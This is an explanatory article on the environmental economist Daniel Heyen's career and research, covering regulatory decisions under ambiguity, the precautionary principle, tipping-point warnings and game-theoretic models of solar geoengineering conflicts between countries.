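# Daniel Heyen, environmental economist: career and research

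## Who is Daniel Heyen, and where has Heyen worked?

Daniel Heyen is a German environmental economist who holds the Chair of Environmental Economics at RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, a state university in Rhineland-Palatinate. Heyen is an applied theorist who builds small mathematical models of decisions to work out what a consistent decision-maker, or several with opposed aims, would do. One line of Heyen's research studies decisions a society must make while it is uncertain and could still learn more, such as whether to approve a new pesticide. The other studies disagreements between countries over how to use an environmental technology, nearly always solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight. Before joining RPTU, Heyen earned a doctorate at Heidelberg University and held research posts at the London School of Economics (LSE) and ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal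 institute of technology.

### Heidelberg

Heyen came to economics from mathematics and physics. Heidelberg University's 2013 web page about a research grant, *DFG Research project*, still lists Heyen as "Dipl. Math.", an old German mathematics degree roughly equivalent to a master's. Heyen's doctorate in economics grew out of a project in which economists were a small minority.

Heyen was one of eight doctoral students in "The Global Governance of Climate Engineering", a project that the Marsilius-Kolleg, Heidelberg's centre for interdisciplinary research, ran from August 2009 to July 2012. According to Heidelberg University's *The Global Governance of Climate Engineering*, the budget was 600,000 euros from the Excellence Initiative, a German public programme for university research. The environmental economist Timo Goeschl, the geographer Hans Gebhardt and the environmental physicist Ulrich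 Platt had applied for the money. Each student had a separate subproject, in fields including international law, philosophy and psychology. The Marsilius-Kolleg's *Das neue Marsilius-Projekt „The Global Governance of Climate Engineering“* lists Heyen's subproject as a study of cost-benefit decisions under uncertainty, with climate engineering as the example. Goeschl was its main supervisor, and three physicists and a psychologist also took part. The doctoral students met every week and the whole group once a month.

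The project's economists were to weigh the costs and benefits of each technology under uncertainty and work out what strategic effects to expect from it. Heyen's job as a doctoral student therefore already covered both of Heyen's later lines of research.

Heidelberg University's *Project Outline* distinguishes two kinds of climate engineering. One acts on the cause of warming by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting forests on a huge scale or fertilising the oceans. The other, called solar geoengineering or solar radiation management, leaves the greenhouse gases in place and reduces the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The most popular proposal is to put sulphur particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little of the incoming light.

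The attraction of climate engineering is its speed. Heyen (2015), in *Five Essays in the Economics of Climate Engineering, Research, and Regulation*, examined the two usual reasons for taking it seriously. One is to buy time by holding temperatures down while economies rebuild their energy systems. The other is to have a last resort if temperatures rise suddenly and disastrously. Heyen thought both reasons rested on stronger assumptions than their supporters tend to notice. Buying time requires somebody who can commit to a schedule of cooling for decades. If the cooling stopped early, temperatures would climb fast, and much climate damage depends on the rate of change. The last resort works as intended only if people now and people later agree on what counts as an emergency. Scientists could also foresee side effects on rainfall and ozone but hardly quantify them, and in 2015 it was unclear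 whether anyone could make the technology work at all without years of costly development.

*Five Essays* is Heyen's doctoral dissertation, submitted in February 2015, with Goeschl as supervisor and the economist Anastasios Xepapadeas as second supervisor. Two of the essays examine conflicts over the use of solar geoengineering, one between generations and the other between countries, and how the prospect of such a conflict affects the incentive to develop the technology. The other three are about uncertainty and learning. Heyen included uncertainty in the essays on conflict only "in the crudest form", if at all, so that the strategic problem stands out.

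The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of basic research, funded the work on uncertainty through a separate grant. Starting in 2013, Goeschl and Heyen studied how much a regulator should find out before deciding. The university's page gives the project's dates as 2013 to 2015, but DFG's record, *Information Acquisition under Fundamental Uncertainty*, lists 2017 as the end date. According to that record, the applicants had asked for six more months to study whether one agency should both gather the information and write the rules, or whether a government should split the two tasks.

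That project rests on two concepts which run through nearly everything Heyen has written on uncertainty since. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by receiving a piece of information before acting. Suppose a pesticide brings society 10 million euros if it is harmless and costs it 30 million if it is harmful, and the regulator thinks the two cases equally likely. Approval then has an expected result of minus 10 million, so without further research the regulator bans the product and gets zero. With a perfect test the regulator would approve in the harmless half of cases and ban in the other half:

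$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5 \text{ million euros.}$$

The test is therefore worth up to 5 million. A test that could not change the decision would be worth nothing here.

Ambiguity is uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't describe. If the pesticide belongs to a new class of chemicals, the regulator may know only that the chance of harm is between 10 and 60 percent. With the same payoffs, the expected result of approval then ranges from a gain of 6 million to a loss of 14 million, so choosing the highest expected value no longer gives a clear answer. One rule that does is maxmin expected utility, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided an axiomatic basis in 1989. It considers the whole set of distributions and selects the action whose worst expected result is best. Here that action is a ban, because a result of zero is better than a loss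 of 14 million.

Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even for one fixed emissions scenario, Heyen cited a likely range of 1.4 to 3.1 degrees Celsius for warming by the end of the century, and warming could still exceed that range. Many economists read maxmin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. The dissertation's last essay concludes that a regulator who follows maxmin does not necessarily want to do more research first.

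### London and Zurich

From February 2016 to January 2018, Heyen was a postdoctoral researcher at LSE's Grantham Research Institute on Climate Change and the Environment. The months come from *Daniel Heyen*, a staff profile at the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, which LSE runs with the University of Leeds. The DFG funded Heyen again, this time through a personal research fellowship. It was very probably *Knowing what we don't know (and won't learn)*, which was held in the United Kingdom in the same years and had a very similar subject.

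The project planned for that fellowship went beyond ambiguity, in which a regulator knows what could happen but not how likely it is. It was to study possibilities that have not occurred to the regulator at all, such as an undiscovered climate feedback. A regulator may still know that such gaps exist without knowing what is in them, which decision theorists call "conscious unawareness". The project was also to cover "negative learning", where new information misleads. This matters for the timing of climate policy because the case for waiting assumes that waiting makes us better informed.

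Heyen's profile at LSE's Grantham Research Institute lists publications on several subjects from these years. Papers from 2016 cover research and development for environmental technologies. A 2017 paper covers maximum-likelihood updating, a way of learning under ambiguity in which the decision-maker keeps only the distributions that made the observed data most likely. Heyen's first paper with the economist Antony Millner on how much it matters to predict the distant future is also from 2017, and the work later appeared in the working paper series of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

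Heyen then moved to ETH Zurich, most likely in 2018, as a postdoctoral researcher at the Chair of Integrative Risk Management and Economics. The London fellowship ended that January, and by 10 December Heyen was giving the Zurich chair as an affiliation on the working paper *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018). Heyen remained connected to LSE as a visiting fellow, and the 2019 journal version of the paper lists both ETH and LSE as Heyen's affiliations.

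### Kaiserslautern

The date of Heyen's appointment as professor is less certain than the rest of the career. The earliest dated evidence of the chair on the university's own pages is a notice of 1 October 2023 on RPTU's *Environmental Economics*, welcoming a new doctoral student. The chair was already expanding by then, so it had presumably existed for a while. The appointment is said to date from 2021, which is consistent with the notice but not confirmed by it. If that is right, Heyen's employer was initially the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, which became part of RPTU in a merger at the start of 2023.

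Heyen's LSE profile still lists Heyen as "a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich", because the Grantham Research Institute last changed the page on 5 March 2021. That is no longer Heyen's main post, though Heyen remains an associate researcher at ETH. *Early warning systems* (Heyen, Diekert and colleagues, January 2025) lists Heyen's affiliations as RPTU and the old Zurich chair.

On 2 April 2025, RPTU announced that Heyen had become a Fellow of the CESifo Research Network, an international network of economists based in Munich. CESifo chooses members for their expertise and research experience in its specialist fields. That February, Heyen had spent a week in Munich as a visiting researcher at CESifo's partner, the ifo Institute, and presented joint work with Alessandro Tavoni of the University of Bologna. Heyen also sits on the German economists' association's standing committee for environmental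 and resource economics.

### Who works on what

Goeschl is the only co-author from the early years who worked on both lines of research. The Heidelberg grant's main product on uncertainty was *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (2015), a discussion paper by Heyen, Goeschl and Boris Wiesenfarth about regulators who can pay for research before they decide. The forecasting papers with Millner also belong to this line, because they study the value of information, measured by how much a forecast improves the decisions people make with it.

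Goeschl and Heyen studied the strategic side with Juan Moreno-Cruz, now at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their 2013 paper on whether one generation should hand solar geoengineering to the next became the first essay of Heyen's dissertation. Heyen and Moreno-Cruz later worked with Joshua Horton of Harvard on counter-geoengineering, the measures by which one country could offset another's cooling. In Zurich, Heyen wrote *Solar geoengineering governance* (2021) with Lehtomaa, on which coalitions of countries would form and hold together. That same year, Heyen, Joseph Aldy and many others published an article in *Science* on what social scientists could contribute to the subject.

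Since then, Tavoni has been Heyen's most regular collaborator in this line of research. Heyen and Tavoni (2024), in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, reviewed the economic theory and the laboratory experiments. The paper that Heyen took to Munich is called "Public GoBs". A gob is something that can be a good or a bad depending on how much of it there is, and a global thermostat fits that description. *Solar Radiation Management and Trade* (Heyen, Fasoli and colleagues, 2026), the newest paper and also with Tavoni, examines whether the threat of tariffs could restrain a country that wants to cool the planet too much.

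Heyen's research on uncertainty has meanwhile turned to tipping points, thresholds beyond which a fishery or an ice sheet changes abruptly and often permanently. Ecologists had found statistical warning signs that can appear before such a threshold, such as slower recovery from small shocks, but had said much less about how a manager should respond to them. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), Florian Diekert, Heyen, Frikk Nesje and Soheil Shayegh modelled a warning system as an indicator that rises as the threshold approaches and a trigger value that sets off the alarm. Someone has to choose the trigger value, so the information itself becomes part of the decision, much as it was for the Heidelberg regulator who could order more tests.

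A DFG grant now funds more of this work through *Designing Early Warning Systems for Approaching Tipping Points*, a project that began in 2026. The plan is to combine theory with controlled experiments, varying how many signals a warning system gives and how far from the threshold it gives them. RPTU (2026) named Heyen as the supervisor in a job advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher on the project. Some of the planned settings have a single decision-maker and others have several with their own interests, so the same models are meant to include both uncertainty and strategic conflict, which Heyen separated in the dissertation.

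## Does a cautious regulator seek more research?

The precautionary principle holds that regulators should guard against a serious harm even while scientists are unsure whether the harm is real. The European Commission adopted it in 2000, though it has no agreed definition. Heyen's dissertation distinguishes two readings: regulators should build in a margin of safety given what they know now ("better safe than sorry"), or they should find out more before they act ("look before you leap"). The last three essays of the dissertation find that a regulator who wants a margin of safety often does not seek more research, although many supporters of the principle assume that a precautionary mandate also brings more science.

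Heyen modelled the ordinary cost-benefit regulator with expected utility and the precautionary one with maxmin. Let $\pi(\theta,a)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the unknown state of the world is $\theta$. With a single probability distribution $\mu$ for the first regulator and a set $M$ of distributions for the second, they solve

$$\max_a E_\mu[\pi(\theta,a)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a \min_{\mu\in M} E_\mu[\pi(\theta,a)].$$

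When $M$ contains only one distribution, the rules coincide. A wider set means a more cautious regulator. In the theory, the width reflects the regulator's preferences, not the evidence, so two agencies with the same data can have different sets.

### What research is worth to a pessimist

David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that one experiment is statistically more informative than another exactly when it is more valuable to decision-makers who maximize expected utility. Boğaçhan Çelen extended the theorem to maxmin expected utility (MEU) in 2012. In *Informativeness of experiments for MEU*, Heyen and Wiesenfarth (2015) objected to Çelen's definition of value.

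Çelen's decision-maker writes a complete plan, with an action for every possible result, and judges the whole plan by the single worst prior (a belief held before the research). Once a result arrives, however, a maxmin decision-maker looks for the worst updated belief, and that belief can come from a different prior for each result. The decision-maker may then no longer want to follow the plan, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Heyen and Wiesenfarth work backwards instead. For each result $s$ they find the value $V(M_s)$ of the best action against the worst updated belief. Then they average over the results, using the prior that makes the average lowest:

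$$\min_{\mu\in M}\sum_s \Pr\nolimits_\mu(s)\,V(M_s).$$

The two definitions can give quite different numbers. Suppose a food agency must ban either sprouts or cucumbers. It gains 500 million euros if it bans the contaminated one and loses 500 million otherwise. It puts the chance that sprouts are to blame between 3/8 and 5/8, and it has a test that is right 80% of the time. By Çelen's definition the test is worth 300 million, because following it yields that much on average whichever vegetable is to blame. If the agency instead works backwards, it is at worst only about 71% sure that either result is correct, so the test is worth about 206 million.

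The lower figure depends on two fears that no single prior supports. After a "sprouts" result, the agency fears that sprouts were unlikely from the start, and after a "cucumbers" result, it fears the same about cucumbers. The agency is now pessimistic both in the odds it assigns to each result and in how it interprets that result, and the main paper depends on this. Heyen and Wiesenfarth did not prove that Blackwell's theorem holds under their definition.

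### Learning from a range of probabilities

The simplest way to learn from a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to every one of them, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Take, as an illustration, a regulator who puts the probability that a product is harmful between 0.2 and 0.8 and orders a test that is right 80% of the time. After a "harmful" result, a prior probability $p$ becomes

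$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p+0.2(1-p)},$$

so the range moves to about 0.50 to 0.94. A second "harmful" result moves it to about 0.80 to 0.98. A range from 0 to 1 never moves, however many tests the regulator orders, because 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's 2007 model of learning under ambiguity avoids this problem by dropping priors that fit the data badly. It keeps a prior only if that prior makes the observed data at least a fraction $\alpha$ as likely as the best-fitting prior does. In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Heyen (2014) used two urns to show a strange side effect of this rule.

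Each urn contains one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's color in the risky urn, and nobody knows what decided it in the ambiguous urn. A bettor wins a dollar if a black ball is drawn. The bettor is maxmin, meaning they value a bet by its lowest expected payoff, and they consider every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball in the ambiguous urn is black. Before any draw, the bet is worth 1/2 in the risky urn and 1/3 in the ambiguous one, so the bettor prefers the risky urn, as ambiguity-averse people usually do.

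Now a black ball comes out of each urn and goes back in. The risky bet rises to 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the best-fitting prior is certainty that the third ball is black. With $\alpha = 4/5$, the bettor discards every prior that gives a black third ball less than a 3/5 chance. After updating, the lowest remaining probability is 3/4, and the bet is worth at least

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{7}{12},$$

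which is more than 5/9. The bettor has switched to the ambiguous urn even though the evidence about both urns was identical.

A smaller $\alpha$ prevents the switch in this example, but Heyen proved that for every $\alpha$ above zero, the switch returns with some larger urn and some run of draws. Heyen proposed two fixes. The first protects certain priors from rejection, including the one that treats all compositions as equally likely. The second never rejects a prior but forbids the decision-maker to start with the full range from 0 to 1. Heyen preferred the second because it is simpler and excludes only an extreme degree of ambiguity aversion.

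The 2014 paper calls the switch a clear contradiction of ambiguity aversion. Heyen dropped that claim in the journal article that grew out of the paper, *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (2017). The bettor still values every bet by the worst remaining belief and so is still ambiguity averse. Dynamic inconsistency doesn't explain the switch either.

The article attributes the switch to selecting the best-fitting priors, which favours extreme ones. After one black ball, a bettor who began with the range 0 to 1 gives a black third ball a probability of at least 3/4, while one who began with the range 1/4 to 3/4 gives it at least 4/7. The bettor with the wider range was more pessimistic before the draw but is now more optimistic. (The article gives these probabilities as the values of the bet. The correct values are about 0.58 and 0.52, but the order is the same.) Under full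 Bayesian updating, a wider set of priors always stays at least as wide, so this reversal cannot occur. Heyen recommends that method, and the main paper uses it.

### Sprouts, cucumbers and a pesticide

In the main paper, *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity*, Heyen and colleagues model a regulator who must choose between two actions without knowing which of two states the world is in. Neither action is best in both states. Before acting, the regulator chooses how precise the research should be and pays for it. The research can come back right, wrong or inconclusive. More precise research is right more often but costs more.

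One example is the 2011 outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* in Europe, which killed 53 people. Officials blamed Spanish cucumbers, costing growers and others several hundred million euros, before suspicion moved to bean sprouts from a German farm. The payoffs are those of the food agency above. In the other example, the US Environmental Protection Agency must decide whether to approve a new pesticide. Approval gains 500 million dollars if the product is harmless and loses 500 million if it is harmful, while refusal yields zero. The agency could test on mice, rabbits or apes, with each test more reliable and more expensive than the last. In both examples, the cost-benefit regulator treats the two states as equally likely, and the maxmin regulator considers probabilities from 3/8 to 5/8.

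The table gives the expected benefit of research minus its cost, in millions of euros for the outbreak and of dollars for the pesticide.

| Case and rule | Low precision | Medium precision | High precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outbreak, expected utility | 261 | 322 | 310 |
| Outbreak, maxmin | 197 | 295 | 299 |
| Pesticide, expected utility | 103 | 106 | 73 |
| Pesticide, maxmin | 48 | 46 | 11 |

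Caution raises the best choice from medium to high in the outbreak and lowers it from medium to low for the pesticide. The maxmin margins are only 4 million and 2 million, and the authors chose the underlying numbers for illustration, so the algebra matters more than the table.

In the outbreak, a perfect test would be worth 500 million to either regulator, because a correct ban pays the same in both states. With an imperfect test, the maxmin regulator acts on the worst belief that the result leaves open, and so gains less from poor research than the cost-benefit regulator does. Better research narrows that gap. Before costs, going from low to high precision is worth 212 million to the maxmin regulator and 159 million to the cost-benefit regulator. Heyen and colleagues call this difference the Precautionary Learning Effect.

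It is present in the pesticide case too, but there research has value only if it clears a harmless product. If research finds harm, the agency gets zero, the same as it would have without the research. The maxmin regulator puts the chance that the product is harmless at 3/8 instead of 1/2, which cuts the value of a perfect test from 250 million to 187.5 million. Under the Research Pessimism Effect, spending a lot on research that will probably end in a refusal looks like a poor deal to this regulator.

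Which effect is larger depends on the asymmetry, the gap between a correct decision's payoff in the good state and in the bad state. When the asymmetry is zero, as in the outbreak example, the Research Pessimism Effect disappears and caution leads to more research. As the asymmetry grows, research pessimism grows in proportion while precautionary learning stays constant. The net effect turns negative, so that caution leads to less research, before the asymmetry equals the cost of a wrong decision. In the pesticide example, the asymmetry and the cost of a wrong decision are both 500 million, so the net effect is already negative. If the asymmetry is larger than that cost, the net effect stays at the same negative level.

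Heyen and colleagues proved the Precautionary Learning Effect, the positive half of this result, only for narrow ranges of priors. With wide ranges it can reverse, even in the outbreak case, whereas research pessimism still holds for wider ranges. The overall pattern also holds for narrow ranges when research results follow a normal distribution.

The model also requires a wrong decision to cost the same in both states, and this restriction seems to matter a great deal. The pesticide in the previous section doesn't meet it, since a mistaken ban costs 10 million euros and a mistaken approval 30 million. With those payoffs and the paper's own test, moving from low to high precision is worth about 2.65 million to the cost-benefit regulator and 2.78 million to the maxmin regulator. The cautious regulator now gains more from research because it puts more weight on the costlier mistake, which better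 tests prevent. People who argue for precaution usually have in mind products whose possible harm far exceeds their benefit, so the pesticide result should not be read as a general law about new substances.

As a remedy, Heyen proposes splitting the mandate so that cost-benefit analysis governs the research and maxmin governs the final decision. This removes the pessimism about which result the research will produce. In the paper's pesticide example, the net benefits become roughly 71, 92 and 67 million for low, medium and high precision, so the agency returns to medium precision. In his dissertation, Heyen claims that the split would "unambiguously" improve the regulator's knowledge, which is too strong because precautionary learning can reverse. The 2015 paper says only that the split might reconcile precaution with learning.

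The amount of research also depends heavily on how the research office values a result. In the calculation, the office adopts the final regulator's pessimistic reading. If it used its own even odds throughout, it would order exactly as much research as an ordinary cost-benefit agency, because in the model both rules lead to the same action after a clear result.

### How much depends on maxmin

The Research Pessimism Effect exists because maxmin uses the worst distribution to set the odds of each research result as well as to evaluate the final choice. Other models of precaution do not need maxmin. Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, whose work Heyen discusses, kept expected utility and studied irreversible choices, such as consuming a product that may turn out to be toxic. In their setting, the prospect of better information later is a reason to consume less now. Caution is therefore compatible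 with learning, but the information comes from waiting, and nobody has to decide how much to acquire.

Critics object to both the precautionary principle and the maxmin rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Martin Peterson have called the principle inconsistent, and others say that it stifles innovation and gives undue weight to irrational fears. Defenders of maxmin reply that nobody knows enough about a new chemical to justify using a single probability.

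Heyen called the rule "inflexible and extreme" in the 2014 paper because the width of the set is practically the only way to express how averse to ambiguity someone is. This is a problem for a public agency, which cannot determine from data how wide the set should be, even though the width affects how much research it orders. Heyen also acknowledged that ambiguity-sensitive rules cannot at once be fully general, produce consistent plans over time, and lead to choices that don't depend on events that did not happen.

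Heyen and colleagues expected other ambiguity-averse rules to produce similar effects on research, but left this to future work. One candidate is the "smooth" model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, which takes every distribution into account and gives the bad ones extra weight.

### Warnings before a tipping point

Information can also change how much risk people take afterwards, even if they don't follow maxmin. In *Balancing the Risk of Tipping*, Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2024) studied a manager who gains by pushing a system harder, for example by catching more fish, without knowing where its tipping point lies. The manager has a warning system of the kind described in the previous section, and its indicator could be the correlation between successive measurements. The manager updates their belief about where the tipping point lies based on whether the alarm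 sounds.

The manager takes more cautious early steps with such a system than without it. If no warning comes, the later steps are bolder, because silence is evidence that the next step is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager sees a 30% chance that the next step crosses the threshold, and that the alarm sounds before 80% of crossings and 20% of safe steps. Silence then lowers the chance to about 10%, which may be low enough to justify a step that seemed reckless before. According to *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, a summary from Diekert's university, the University of Augsburg, the total risk of tipping can end up higher than with no warning system.

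The system may still be worthwhile, since the manager may gain enough from the bolder steps to justify the risk. But the trigger that adds the most economic value differs from the one that reduces risk most. The authors conclude that the trigger should lie between the two, at a point that depends on how the manager weighs money against safety.

The work appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2025 as *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*. In its model, tipping depends directly on what the manager does, which suits a fishery better than a system that outside forces could also tip. In the follow-up *Early warning systems*, Heyen and colleagues found that the best design also depends on how much damage tipping would cause and on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

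## What happens when countries disagree about how far to cool the planet?

Reflecting sunlight changes the temperature for everybody, so whoever controls the technology also decides for people who want less cooling, or none. Heyen's first model of this problem, published in 2013, is about a disagreement between generations, but nearly all of Heyen's later work on solar geoengineering is about disagreements between countries.

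### One generation and the next

Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz noticed that commentators had drawn at least five different conclusions from similar premises. Some wanted to develop technology for cooling the planet as insurance in case the climate is very sensitive to emissions, and some thought developing it would leave emissions policy unchanged. Others expected it to weaken emission cuts, or wanted to ban the research because later generations would overuse the technology. One could even argue that the present generation may cut emissions less because later generations will cool the planet so much anyway.

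In the model, the present generation chooses how far to cut emissions and whether to pay for developing the technology. Only afterwards does it become clear how sensitive the climate is to carbon. If the next generation has the technology, it picks the amount of cooling $D$ that minimizes

$$\lambda^2(1-A-D)^2+(1-\beta)\rho D.$$

The 1 stands for the rise in atmospheric carbon without any policy, and $A$ is the share of it that the present generation prevents. The climate's sensitivity is $\lambda$, and $\rho$ is the damage from side effects per unit of cooling. The present generation counts this damage in full, but the next ignores a share $\beta$ of it, perhaps because it panics in an emergency or because firms and researchers lobby for cooling.

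In the paper's example, there is a one-in-ten chance that the climate is twice as sensitive as normal, and $\rho$ is 1.15. Without the technology, the present generation prevents 56.5% of the carbon rise. In the benchmark case, with the technology and unbiased successors, it prevents 50.4%, and the successors cool only if the climate proves sensitive.

A bias of up to about 14% has no effect. Between 14% and 26%, the present generation cuts emissions further as the bias grows, by just enough to leave its successors no reason to cool an insensitive climate. Above 26%, it stops trying to prevent that cooling and holds its cuts at 57.5%, slightly more than it would make without the technology. These results assume that development is cheap. Once the bias passes roughly 41%, the present generation withholds the technology even if developing it costs nothing.

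So the fear of overuse never reduces emission cuts below the benchmark. But the benchmark is lower than the level of cuts without the technology, which is what many critics worry about. Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz reply that this is a sensible trade-off between two ways of reducing the same damage, not moral hazard. Their reply assumes that the present generation weighs its successors' losses as heavily as its own costs, but such a generation would probably have cut emissions long ago. The model is therefore more useful for checking whether arguments are consistent than for predicting what real governments would do with a cheap technology.

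### Free riders and free drivers

A country may free ride, contributing too little to cooling the planet because it benefits from what others provide. The opposite problem is the "free driver," the economist Martin Weitzman's term for a country that finds cooling so cheap that it cools the planet more than is best for all.

Both appear in the two-country model that Heyen published in 2016, which is also the second essay of the dissertation. As an illustration with the same structure, let country A's ideal be 1 unit of cooling and country B's ideal 3. With efforts $e_A$ and $e_B$, a country whose ideal is $a_i$ loses

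$$\tfrac12\,(e_A+e_B-a_i)^2+\tfrac c2\,e_i^2.$$

The total amount of cooling affects every country, but each country pays only for its own effort. If cooling is expensive, with $c=4$, country A supplies 0.08 and country B supplies 0.58. The total of 0.67 falls short of 1, the level that minimizes their joint loss. Heyen expects this kind of free riding with costly methods such as filtering carbon dioxide out of the air.

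When the cost parameter $c$ is 0.1, country B supplies 2.73 units of cooling and country A supplies none. The best total for the two countries together would be 1.95. This is called free driving, where the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone, and Heyen expects it if particles in the stratosphere are used to cool the planet. A's loss is now 1.49, compared with 0.50 if there were no cooling.

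A can benefit from being "driven". At $c=1$, B is still the only supplier but stops at 1.5, so A gets nearly its ideal temperature and pays nothing. In this illustration, A is worse off than without the technology only when $c$ falls below 0.5.

Heyen was mainly interested in how the expected conflict affects research. In the model, each country decides how much to contribute to developing the technology before any cooling takes place. If the contributions reach a known threshold, both countries can use the technology, and otherwise neither can. This setup removes the usual free riding on others' research, so any remaining distortion comes from how the countries expect to use the technology.

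With $c=4$, the two countries could save 2.0 in total if they used the technology well. They know they will underuse it, so together they would pay at most 1.53 to develop it and would not fund a worthwhile project costing 1.8. With $c=0.1$, the incentive to develop it is too strong. B alone would pay up to 4.09, more than the 3.90 that both countries together could save from the best possible use, while A would pay up to 0.99 to prevent development. Heyen calls such spending "counter-R&D". If it cancels research one for one, the combined incentive drops to 3.10 and is no longer too strong, but the countries would be spending against each other before the technology exists.

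### Counter-geoengineering

Free driving depends on A being unable to counteract B's cooling. Counter-geoengineering would let A do so. It could neutralize the particles, for example by injecting a base that reacts with sulphate or by making the particles clump together and fall out of the air sooner. It could also release something that warms the planet, such as a strong greenhouse gas. Neither method existed in 2019, when Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz asked in their paper whether the mere threat of counter-geoengineering could restrain a free driver.

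In the illustration with $c=0.1$, A's best reply to B's 2.73 units of cooling is 1.57 units of warming. B's best reply to that is 4.15 units of cooling, A then warms more, and the replies stop changing only when A's effort is about -9.0 (warming) and B's is about 11.0 (cooling). The countries choose simultaneously, so these replies are steps in an argument, not moves over time. Total cooling is 1.90, very near the joint optimum. About nine-tenths of the loss comes from the countries cancelling out each other's efforts.

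| Outcome at c = 0.1 | Total cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Joint loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No cooling | 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| B cools alone | 2.73 | 1.49 | 0.41 | 1.90 |
| A counteracts B | 1.90 | 4.50 | 6.60 | 11.10 |
| Joint optimum | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

If A cannot counteract B's cooling, B refuses any deal on the joint optimum because it does better alone. If A can counteract, B's alternative to a deal is a loss of 6.60, so B gladly accepts. The threat then improves the outcome without A carrying it out. But in this example A is exactly indifferent between the joint optimum and no cooling. If A wanted even slightly less cooling, it would prefer a ban on all intervention, and B would accept that too rather than fight. The joint loss would then be around 5, far worse than if B cooled alone.

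These three outcomes appear in the 2019 paper as the climate clash, the deployment treaty (members choose the cooling that is best for them jointly) and the moratorium treaty (nobody cools or warms). In the basic model, the world is too warm on average, cooling and warming cost the same, and global temperature is the only part of the climate that matters. The two countries know everything about the technology but cannot pay each other. They first decide whether to sign one of the treaties, and they act on their own if they don't. If both treaties are acceptable but the countries disagree about which is better, they sign the moratorium treaty.

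Heyen and colleagues calibrated the model with cost estimates for sulphur particles and with a 2015 estimate by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel that economies grow fastest at an average temperature of about 13 °C. On average, countries want 2.1 °C of cooling. The authors left the size of the disagreement open, since it is the hardest number to pin down. They measure it as half the gap between the two countries' ideal temperatures. Solving the model at their values gives these ranges, leaving aside near-perfect agreement:

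| Disagreement (°C) | Only cooling possible | Counteraction possible | Effect on joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Free riding | Free riding | None |
| 0.40 to 0.94 | Free driving | Climate clash | Worse |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | Free driving | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 0.99 to 1.8 | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 1.8 to 2.0 | Deployment treaty | Moratorium | Worse |
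| 2.0 to 2.9 | Free driving | Moratorium | Worse |
| Above 2.9 | Free driving | Moratorium | Better |

Suppose two countries had average pre-industrial temperatures of 16 and 10 °C. If both consider 13 °C ideal, their disagreement is 3 °C. If each instead wants a temperature halfway between its pre-industrial average and 13 °C, their disagreement is 1.5 °C.

At the authors' best estimates, counter-geoengineering helps only in a small fraction of cases, and only when disagreement is extreme. The threat of a clash can make countries much more willing to cooperate, as LSE's summary of the paper stresses, but much of the extra cooperation is a moratorium, which often wins only because of the tie-breaking rule. If countries always chose the deployment treaty when both treaties were acceptable, every disagreement above 0.94 °C would end in the joint optimum. The authors admit that their verdict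 would then be much more positive. They justify the rule by saying that people may regard wrongly intervening as worse than wrongly holding back.

The outcome also depends on the ratio of benefits to costs. If cooling is cheaper than estimated, the clash occurs under a narrower range of conditions and some treaty becomes almost certain. If cooling is more expensive, or climate damage is smaller, free riding and the clash both become more likely. A large difference between the costs of cooling and warming, in either direction, also favours the clash. The deployment treaty does best when warming costs about five times as much as cooling.

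Finus and Furini (2022) called these scenarios "a bit far-fetched, a mix of science fiction and war games". That seems fair as a comment on the technology, but the logic is harder to dismiss because it applies to any quick way of undoing another country's cooling. The cost function is a weaker point. It assumes that the first bit of warming costs almost nothing, so A always starts to counteract as soon as B overshoots. A country that first had to build an expensive warming programme might well tolerate a small overshoot, and some of the clashes in the second row of the table would disappear.

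The analysis leaves out payments between countries because voters and governments often reject them. In theory, they could always make the joint optimum attractive to both sides. The laboratory experiment in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* gives some support for leaving them out, since payments improved the results only modestly. Countries can also put pressure on a free driver in other ways, such as through tariffs, which Heyen and Tavoni have since studied.

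### More countries and cheaper cooling

With more than two countries, the outcome also depends on which ones join a treaty. Heyen and colleagues ran their model with seven countries, one wanting strong cooling and six wanting moderate cooling. Every stable coalition consisted of the country wanting strong cooling and some or all of the others. When countries could counteract each other's cooling, at least a partial coalition held across a wider range of disagreements. Full cooperation stayed fairly unattractive to the country wanting strong cooling, because its wishes would count for only one-seventh of the decision.

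A country in that model considers whether it would gain by leaving the coalition if every other member stayed. This assumption is convenient but unrealistic for diplomats. In *Solar geoengineering governance*, Heyen and Lehtomaa considered countries that look further ahead. Suppose three countries jointly limit cooling and one thinks of leaving to save money. It gains by leaving if the other two would carry on, but it may prefer to stay if its exit would break up the coalition and leave the country that wants the most cooling free to do as it likes.

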